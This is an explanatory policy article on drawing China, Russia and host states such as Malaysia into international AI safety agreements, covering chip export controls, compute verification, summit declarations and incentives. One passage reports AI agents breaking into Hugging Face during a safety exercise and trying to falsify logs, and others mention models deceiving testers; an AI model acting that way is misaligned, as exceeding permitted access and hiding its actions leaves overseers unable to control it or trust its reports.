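# Bringing rival and non-cooperating states into international AI agreements: incentives, export controls and verification

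## Which states are meant, and what would they be complying with?

In an international agreement on AI safety, states accept limits or duties on building and using the most capable AI systems. Advocates of such an agreement fear catastrophic harm from these systems and a race between states to have them first. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes that race as a possible source of heightened tension. Companies in the United States and allied countries build most of the leading systems and design most of the chips that run them. Other states compete with this supply chain, are cut off from it by sanctions, or have a minor part in it. An agreement that excludes all of these states may not last.

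"Compliance" has two meanings here. A Malaysian company that follows an American export rule obeys a foreign law that Malaysia had no part in making, while a state that keeps an agreement does what it promised. The two can look identical from outside (the same chips stay in the same building), but they have different motives and fail in different ways.

Aolani Cloud, a company with a Cayman Islands holding structure and a Singapore venture firm among its investors, rents out servers with Nvidia chips at a data centre in Malaysia. According to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, it began leasing servers with Nvidia's H100 chips to ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, in February 2025. It then planned a far larger installation of about 36,000 of the newer B200 chips, at a likely hardware cost of more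 than $2.5 billion. US law bars the export of B200s to China, but under the lease the chips stay outside China and ByteDance uses them over a network without owning them. An American designer, a Taiwanese factory, a Cayman holding company, a Malaysian site and a Chinese tenant all have a part in this one installation, so any rule about it has to specify which of them it binds.

### Four positions around one supply chain

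China is the only rival with its own developers at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek all train their own models. If China joined an agreement, it could restrain these companies through domestic law, which no foreign government can do. Every limit that other states accepted without China would give Chinese firms time to catch up or pull ahead.

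Russia, Iran and North Korea are, like China, in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, counts 18 other members. Russia, Iran and North Korea have little capacity to train frontier models, so their signatures would add little to a cap on training, and their refusal would probably not make one fail soon. They could still do damage by running models that others have published, taking in smuggled chips or offering a site for someone else's project, and states already under heavy sanctions have few further penalties to fear. Their absence would matter much more to an agreement about use, such as one against AI-assisted cyberattacks.

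Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states host or trade in Western chips while dealing with both sides. Malaysia has drawn nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The chip analyst Dylan Patel put Malaysia's added capacity over a few years at around three gigawatts, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* discussion in January 2025. Another participant, Jimmy Goodrich, described a large Nvidia cluster at a site of the Malaysian group YTL, with a Chinese company operating the data centre next door. Host governments can find out who rents what and make disclosure a condition of doing business. They can also host work that other states have agreed to stop.

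In 2024, according to The Decoder, the US government forced G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance. If G42 had refused, it would have lost access to Nvidia chips and a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft.

Most other states have no frontier developer and only weak ties to any. Goodrich asked, for example, whether giant AI facilities in Kazakhstan would help or harm American security. Such states can't train a frontier system today, but they have land, some have cheap power, and a developer who wants to escape a rule can rent facilities there. Their position can change fast, as Malaysia's did. They may also want an agreement to give them access to the technology, which the large powers take for granted. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists wider sharing of AI among the benefits that a trusted system of checks might bring.

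Proposals tend to begin with the United States and China. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest reading their whole study as an answer to how those two governments would check each other under a bilateral deal. The main reason for starting with these two is that an agreement needs fewer parties when fewer governments hold the world's AI chips. Most of the largest AI installations were in the United States when Goodrich surveyed the field in January 2025, and China has the developers most able to compete with the companies that own them. Scher and Thiergart observe that export controls help by keeping the chips concentrated.

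They also grant that a deal with China may be unnecessary for a while. If export controls on chips and very strong security around American models preserved the US lead, Washington could govern frontier AI through domestic law alone. ByteDance's lease complicates both export controls and a deal with China. It gave a Chinese developer a great deal of computing power without any smuggled chips, in a third country that a deal between Washington and Beijing would not bind.

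### Why chips are the usual handle

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. It comes from AI chips, which are processors built to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200 or Huawei's Ascend series. An AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. To train a model, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until its output improves, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less compute per answer, but the total adds up across millions of users.

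An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, and no one can recall it. A state with no frontier developer of its own, and no friendly ties to one abroad, can therefore still obtain a capable system.

The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The planned Malaysian installation gives a feel for the scale. A B200 performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. Suppose that all 36,000 chips work on one model for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) and reach 40 per cent of their top speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data:

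36,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

For comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a twentieth of the figure above. The same calculation explains much of the interest in counting chips. A chip count alone does not show what anybody trained, because half as many chips running for twice as long would give the same total. But an inspector who also knows how fast the chips are and how long they have been at a site can calculate the largest training run the site could have done, without seeing the developer's code.

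The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for building checks around compute. First, frontier AI needs it, in amounts that have doubled about every six months for a decade. Second, large clusters of chips are bulky and easier to spot than data or algorithms. Third, compute is measurable. Fourth, it is excludable, meaning that a supplier can withhold it, whereas files can be copied freely. Fifth, very few companies can make the chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

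Controlling AI through computing hardware is less effective when a developer rents capacity in another country, spreads one training run over many small sites, finds algorithms that need fewer chips, or runs a model whose weights are public.

Excludability would let states enforce a shared agreement through chips, but, as the Board concedes, it also lets one state use chips against another, and the United States already does so.

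### Controls, agreements and promises

An export control is a national law that requires a licence to send listed goods or technology to certain places, users or uses. It applies whether or not the target consents. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these rules, explains one of them in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company is located. The requirement therefore covers ByteDance's Singapore office as well as its Beijing headquarters.

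In the Malaysian data centre, the rules reach the parties very unevenly.

- **Nvidia** answers to US law directly. It may not sell B200s to ByteDance without a licence. Selling them to a cloud company in Malaysia was another matter when Aolani made its plans: Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* notes that such exports typically needed no licence at all, only compliance checks.
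- **Aolani** is not American, but US export law follows the chip. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) summarises, an operator in its position needs a US licence to go on renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company.
- **ByteDance** meets all this mainly as a refusal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) places the new duties on the companies that supply the hardware and those that hold it afterwards, and a tenant does neither.
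- **The Malaysian government** is not itself bound by these rules, which put their duties on companies. It did sign a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025, and under that text Malaysia is to align with American export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. Such a duty would come from Malaysia's own signature and not from the American rules. Tolerating evasion could be costly in any case: The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that do so and may answer with import restrictions or blacklisting.
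- **The Chinese government** has no duty here of any kind. If a smuggler carries a B200 into Shenzhen, somebody has broken American law, but China has broken no promise.

Malaysia has publicly gone along with the American rules. According to AsiaOne, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that data-centre operators should comply with the new American restrictions, while his ministry was still asking Washington what the restrictions meant. Malaysia has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the United States, its chip supplier, because data centres made up 35 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

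Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required its own permit for anyone who exports American AI chips from the country or moves them through it, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that the ministry based the measure on a section of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act about goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. A chip that stays in Malaysia while a tenant abroad uses it is neither exported nor in transit, so the permit rule does not appear to apply to the lease.

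An agreement instead binds the states that accept it, and each of them then has to bind its own companies. Suppose the United States and China agreed to notify each other of any training run above some number of FLOP. China would then have an obligation that it could break. To meet it, China could order ByteDance to report its runs, including those on chips rented abroad. The United States could impose matching duties on its developers and on Nvidia. Aolani, the company between Nvidia and ByteDance, would have no obligations under the agreement unless Malaysia also joined or the United States or China reached it through national law.

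A voluntary commitment is not legally binding. Many AI developers have declared safety tests that they intend to run, and governments sign similar declarations (the next section covers those signed so far). Aolani could announce tomorrow that it will report unusually large training runs and drop the policy the day after, harming only its reputation. Official advice can be nearly as weak. Malaysia's investment agency is to advise data-centre operators against hosting or serving seven companies that the United States has blacklisted, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). Operators will probably follow the advice, but because they fear the American blacklist rather than the agency.

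### Watching, judging and punishing

Discussions of AI agreements often conflate monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring means collecting information. Malaysia, for example, plans a law requiring data centres to disclose their electricity consumption and how many AI chips covered by US controls they import. When The Straits Times reported on the plan, the trade ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China. Operators that supply only the building, power and cooling may themselves have little idea who ultimately uses the machines inside.

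Such figures become verification once someone checks them against a rule. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. At the Malaysian site, that might mean comparing the declared number of chips with the number in the racks, or showing that the chips had too few spare hours for a forbidden training run.

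Export controls and agreements differ in who must be convinced of a violation. An American agency enforcing American export law has to satisfy itself and perhaps an American court. Johari has asked for more, telling Malaysian media that his government had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips and wanted names and shipping manifests before it would act. Under an agreement that demand would be normal, because the other parties have little reason to act on an accusation that only the accuser can check. An agreement also gives the inspected state a motive to help that a state without commitments lacks, since verification lets it demonstrate its own compliance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists this among the purposes of verification.

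Enforcement is the response to a breach. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted seven companies, including the Singapore cloud firm Megaspeed, its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that Megaspeed now needs US approval to obtain American exports and will probably not get it. Speedmatrix had reportedly run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, an arrangement much like ByteDance's. US authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Alibaba calls the listing of Apex a mistake.

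A suspected or even proven breach does not automatically lead to punishment. According to CNA, Reuters reported in June 2026 that the United States had not blacklisted DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies it had flagged as security risks, because the Trump administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

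## What have these states agreed to so far?

No rival of the United States has yet accepted an international agreement that limits how large a model its companies may train. Since 2023, these states have agreed only to declarations, talks and parallel statements. China took part in nearly all of them, but Russia in only a few.

### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

The British government hosted the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration there, as did the European Union. Russia, Iran and North Korea did not. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and promised to study the risks together and keep meeting. The declaration sets no thresholds or reporting duties, so it's hard to say what would count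 as breaking it. The signatories split at the Paris summit in February 2025, where China signed the closing statement but the United States and Britain refused.

Two weeks after Bletchley, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and authorised direct talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, went badly and produced no joint text. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American initiative to restrict a capability.

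In Lima, Peru, that November, the two presidents did agree that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement more broadly, as an accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The leaders' wording would still allow a program that searches satellite images for signs of a missile launch, or one that recommends targets, as long as a person gives the order. The statement is political and does not legally bind either state. It also has no provision for verification, and any evidence of a breach would lie inside some of the most secret systems that either country owns. Sullivan valued it mostly as a precedent, because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI.

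### The United Nations

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, and the United States and China supported each other's texts. The Assembly includes all UN member states, Iran and North Korea among them, but its resolutions are recommendations, which states can ignore without breaking international law.

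States divided when the subject came closer to sovereignty or weapons. In September 2024 the Assembly considered the Pact for the Future, whose annex, the Global Digital Compact, provided for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Russia tried at the last minute to add a clause against UN interference in domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 to set the amendment aside, with Iran and North Korea siding with Russia. That December, Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against a resolution on AI in the military domain, which the United States and China supported.

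The Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, again without a vote. The American position had changed by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. China and Russia voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states. The United States sent a senior adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is a problem for anyone seeking a safety agreement at the UN, because governments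 would have to sign it.

The scientific panel presented its first annual report at the same session. According to Tanner and colleagues, the report put the United States' share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, which supports the case for starting with those two governments. The panel can gather evidence about AI in general, but its co-chairs declined to recommend policies, and it doesn't inspect anyone. Its remit runs for three years, while the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

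### A new organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 (Gokce, Anadolu, 2026), and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

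The agreement establishes WAICO, an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, summarises its aims as promoting cooperation and global governance and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. The summary mentions no limits on models, reporting duties or inspectors. A founding treaty normally binds members to the organisation's rules once it is in force, so the agreement may well be the most binding item in the record, even if it requires very little of AI developers.

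No Western country joined WAICO, and few African ones did. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion in which experts thought the organisation was more about optics than clear commitments. Some also worried that WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing chip and mineral supply chains, would together harden the division of the world into two camps. The two camps still overlap, since Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. In a future agreement, a state with ties to both camps could offer a site that both can visit.

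### Two texts from one summit

Direct talks between the US and China resumed in 2026. The Los Angeles Times attributes the US change of position to Mythos, a model by the US company Anthropic whose ability to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that China confirmed plans for a formal dialogue after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming session as the first on AI between the two governments under Trump.

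That session took place during trade negotiations in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. China's commerce ministry, in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), placed it under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead those consultations, also lead the AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The officials who negotiate tariffs therefore also lead the only regular channel on AI risk between the two countries.

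Xi's state visit to Washington followed immediately, and each government published its own account of the results. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. As Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes it, the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), appeared the next day and lists the same two agreements, with the next round of the dialogue in November.

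The American and Chinese accounts use different terms for the technology. The White House reported that the two leaders had agreed on the term "superintelligence", while Xinhua used "artificial intelligence" throughout. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. The difference is harmless in press releases but could determine which systems a treaty's duties cover.

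Neither government has defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested some possible incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, gave the example of an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through a computer) gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an unintended AI cyberattack that forces a hospital to close.

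Even with a definition, the channel would have a basic weakness as a commitment. A state that receives no warning can't tell whether nothing happened, the other government kept quiet, or the other government didn't know. A government could plausibly be unaware of an incident. VOA reports that earlier in 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify the logs.

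The two sides' ambitions also differ. Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's foreign ministry said it was ready for the dialogue and wanted the UN to have a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further and proposed that the two countries discuss global rules and standards, as Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to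 VOA.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The most specific claim about AI from that meeting comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

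Bessent gave two different descriptions of which decisions the understanding covers. "Any military decisions" would include a single drone choosing a single target, but later in the interview he spoke only of launching a "major military operation", which would not. A person can also be "involved" in a decision by approving a machine's recommendation in two seconds. If Bessent's account is right, the understanding extends the Lima formula from nuclear weapons to conventional war, but it is unclear how far.

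The Chinese account confirms less. According to Xinhua's readout, as relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The passage doesn't mention military operations or attribute a matching promise to Trump. Rediff (2026), an Indian news site, printed both Bessent's and Xinhua's wordings, and only Bessent's includes the military clause. The Chinese readout does say that both sides made a general pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. That report, from 20 November, adds that Washington had not yet published its own account.

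The American account comes from an interview with Bessent and the Chinese one from Xinhua's readout. China hasn't contradicted Bessent in these accounts, and Xi's remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent said. But Xinhua's readout contains nothing about the duties of Chinese commanders.

The one joint text from Shenzhen, a "Declaration toward Peace" issued by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin, does not mention AI. All three governments published nearly identical versions (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The declaration repeats the old formula that nobody can win a nuclear war and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks. Its other subjects are UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with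 it (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

After the meeting, Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, The Korea Times reported. But in his speech to the APEC meeting, he opposed any "globalist" AI regulation, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* in Brazil's Veja. Both statements are consistent with a preference for bilateral understandings over international rules, but neither defines what a guardrail would be.

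It is unconfirmed whether the dialogue's promised November session took place. China's commerce ministry had given the end of November as the deadline. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the same speech and says the two countries were still establishing the incident channel. The reports from Shenzhen say the presidents discussed AI but mention no separate session.

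The two presidents expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports. Neither the plan nor the Miami meeting has an announced AI component, but the two governments could use either to put the military understanding in writing if both want to.

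### What the law at home already requires

Triolo told VOA that for an incident channel to work, each government must first require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then the two must agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Most conceivable agreements would also need domestic reporting requirements, because a government can only pass on or vouch for what its companies are required to tell it.

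China has more of this machinery than its diplomatic record suggests. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file their models with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. The regulator therefore has a register of the main public models and the companies behind them. However, its tests concentrate on content and training data, and the rule does not cover models that a company uses only internally. This is a large gap for a safety agreement, because a developer may have a dangerous system for months before offering it to anyone, and the Hugging Face break-in came out of a test.

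China also introduced rules in November 2025 that require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, within hours in the worst cases. The rules would presumably cover an AI agent that crashed a hospital's computers, but probably not a model that deceived its testers without damaging a network.

The developers' own risk frameworks are voluntary. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework for managing frontier risks, with thresholds for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. Tanner and colleagues summarise the views of experts, who saw the risk categories used in international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) in Chinese AI law as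 well. The experts disagreed on whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before there was evidence of human-level AI.

Russia has fewer existing measures that an international agreement could use. Its main instrument for AI developers has been a 2021 code of ethics, which companies such as Sber and Yandex joined voluntarily, and the state has used special legal regimes to loosen rules for AI experiments. Russia has so few large developers that the government could probably find out what they were doing by asking them, but another government would have no filings or incident reports to check the answers against.

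The United States also has a gap here. Tanner and colleagues describe a presidential order of June 2026 that lets developers voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order rules out any mandatory licence. California requires developers to report some kinds of incident, but a state law gives the federal government little to offer China in exchange for a Chinese duty.

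| Instrument | Date | Rival states inside | Binding? | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | China | No | None |
| US and Chinese General Assembly resolutions on AI | March and July 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | No | None |
| US-China talks in Geneva | May 2024 | China | No agreement reached | None |
| Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | China | No | None |
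| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Created August 2025; first dialogue July 2026 | All UN members | No duties on AI developers | None; the panel reviews evidence but does not inspect |
| WAICO founding agreement | 16 July 2026 | China, Russia | A treaty, with no announced limits on AI | None announced |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | 25–26 September 2026 | China | No; two separate statements | None |
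| Human involvement in major military action | 19 November 2026 | China, on Bessent's account | No; no joint text | None |

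## Why would a rival state join an AI safety agreement, and why might it refuse?

A government will sign an AI agreement only if it expects to be better off with the agreement than without it, and will comply only if it expects cheating to leave it worse off. Speeches are weak evidence of either expectation, because a leader can warn about AI without sacrificing anything. The evidence for a motive is stronger when the government has also made a concession, spent money or changed a policy.

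### Reasons to join

Chinese officials have warned for years that people could lose control of AI. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Xi (2026) told a conference in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Zhang's words come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence. MIRI collected statements that show willingness to cooperate, so the memo doesn't indicate how common such views are in Beijing.

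Some of the scientists in the memo have roles close to government. One is Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. He warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, judged that the association's experts appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks, and saw a hint in one of Xi's speeches that they may be influencing the leadership.

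Fear of losing control leads first to rules at home, though. Cao (2025), in *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*, reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. China can regulate its own companies without a treaty. It needs a treaty only to restrain foreign systems, and it's doubtful how much Chinese officials worry about those. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that they were "not as AGI-pilled" as the Americans, meaning less convinced that somebody will soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task a person can. On his account, talk of losing control therefore seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that they were so unaware,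 since Chinese technologists follow American AI work closely.

Misuse by criminals or terrorists threatens rival governments alike, and concern about it has already shifted US policy. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue, but the team showed little interest until the alarm over Mythos. Washington has another reason to want Beijing's help. In April 2026, a White House memo accused Chinese actors, though not the Chinese government, of copying American models by distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and removing the safeguards. American safety rules for developers don't cover such copies.

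Accidents can cross borders too. The next victim of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could be in another country, and the US-China incident channel is meant for such cases.

A state that is behind may also want an agreement because it fears the leader. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists three options for a rival that can't win the race: accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten escalating coercion such as cyberattacks and blockades. According to Remler, the heads of China's top AI labs complain about their shortage of compute, and some have said they may never catch up. Ding called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", an obvious but ignored danger. He also promised that China would not compete recklessly, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. Putin told Russian schoolchildren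 in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. If he believes that, he has good reason to fear an American lead, but he has not proposed a limit on anyone's training runs. Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet offered to restrain its own developers if the other does the same.

Offers of access to technology have a much better record. G42 sold its Chinese holdings to keep its supply of Nvidia chips, and Malaysia promised in a trade agreement to align with American export controls. China wants relief from those controls. Its delegation raised them in Geneva, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times in November 2026 that China "needs to stop this spiral". China also courts poorer states with its own offers. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, AI centres with six regional organisations and a weather-warning system for 30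 countries. That is only a thousand course places a year for the whole developing world, but a government with no AI industry may have few better offers.

Joining an agreement also gives a state prestige. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes the Shanghai meeting as a crucial venue for Beijing to pitch an alternative model of AI development, and China founded WAICO there. Russia has few large developers but cares about its international standing. In Shenzhen, Putin said that Russia, China and the United States, as "victors in World War II", hold "joint responsibility for maintaining international peace", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. But prestige is a weaker reason to comply than to join, because a state gains most of it by signing, whether or not it complies afterwards.

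### Reasons to refuse

A state that is behind may refuse a limit because it can lock in that state's disadvantage. The Korea Times reports that China rejects three-way nuclear cuts with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is so much smaller. Daily Sabah puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and those of the other two at more than 5,000 each. China faces a similar gap in AI, where the United States has about five times as much computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

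But whether an AI limit would freeze the lag depends on what it limits. If both countries stopped adding chips, the five-to-one ratio would become permanent. A ceiling on the size of any single training run would tend to narrow the gap, because developers at the ceiling would have to stop growing while those below it could continue until they reached it. Each side can therefore propose a limit that applies equally to both but favors itself. Americans are wary of a training-run ceiling. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing pleads that it is behind and wins concessions, as many in Washington now think it did when it entered the World Trade Organization.

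Inspection is a second obstacle, since an inspector in a data centre might learn about model weights, customers or military work. Such fears also arise in open states. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a system of checks for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. China has the further worry that an inspector counting the chips in a Chinese data centre may find smuggled ones, and that the count could be used as evidence in an American export case unless the agreement forbade it.

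Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, replies in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that the parties can agree to check a few narrow claims and withhold everything else, including weights and training data. For example, they might check that a cluster runs finished models and doesn't train any. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in this argument. Its pilot covers one rack of Nvidia chips. Even if the equipment works, a Chinese ministry would have to believe that it reports only what the agreement allows.

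A rival might also refuse because the state proposing an agreement could later abandon it. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its new restrictions on remote access to chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump at the meeting, and The Straits Times reports that their agencies had helped draft the latest curbs. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but he has two years left in office. An analyst in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the midterm elections had already left Trump less room to deliver on promises. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai told Global Times that the elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. Wu may be right, but a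 limit on training would also have to last under Trump's successor.

The United States can also take back its concessions more easily than China can. Washington can cancel a chip licence overnight, but China can't recover a year in which its companies did not train AI models, or information that visiting inspectors have already seen. A cautious government in Beijing would want the United States to deliver its part of the bargain first, and Washington would want China to do the same.

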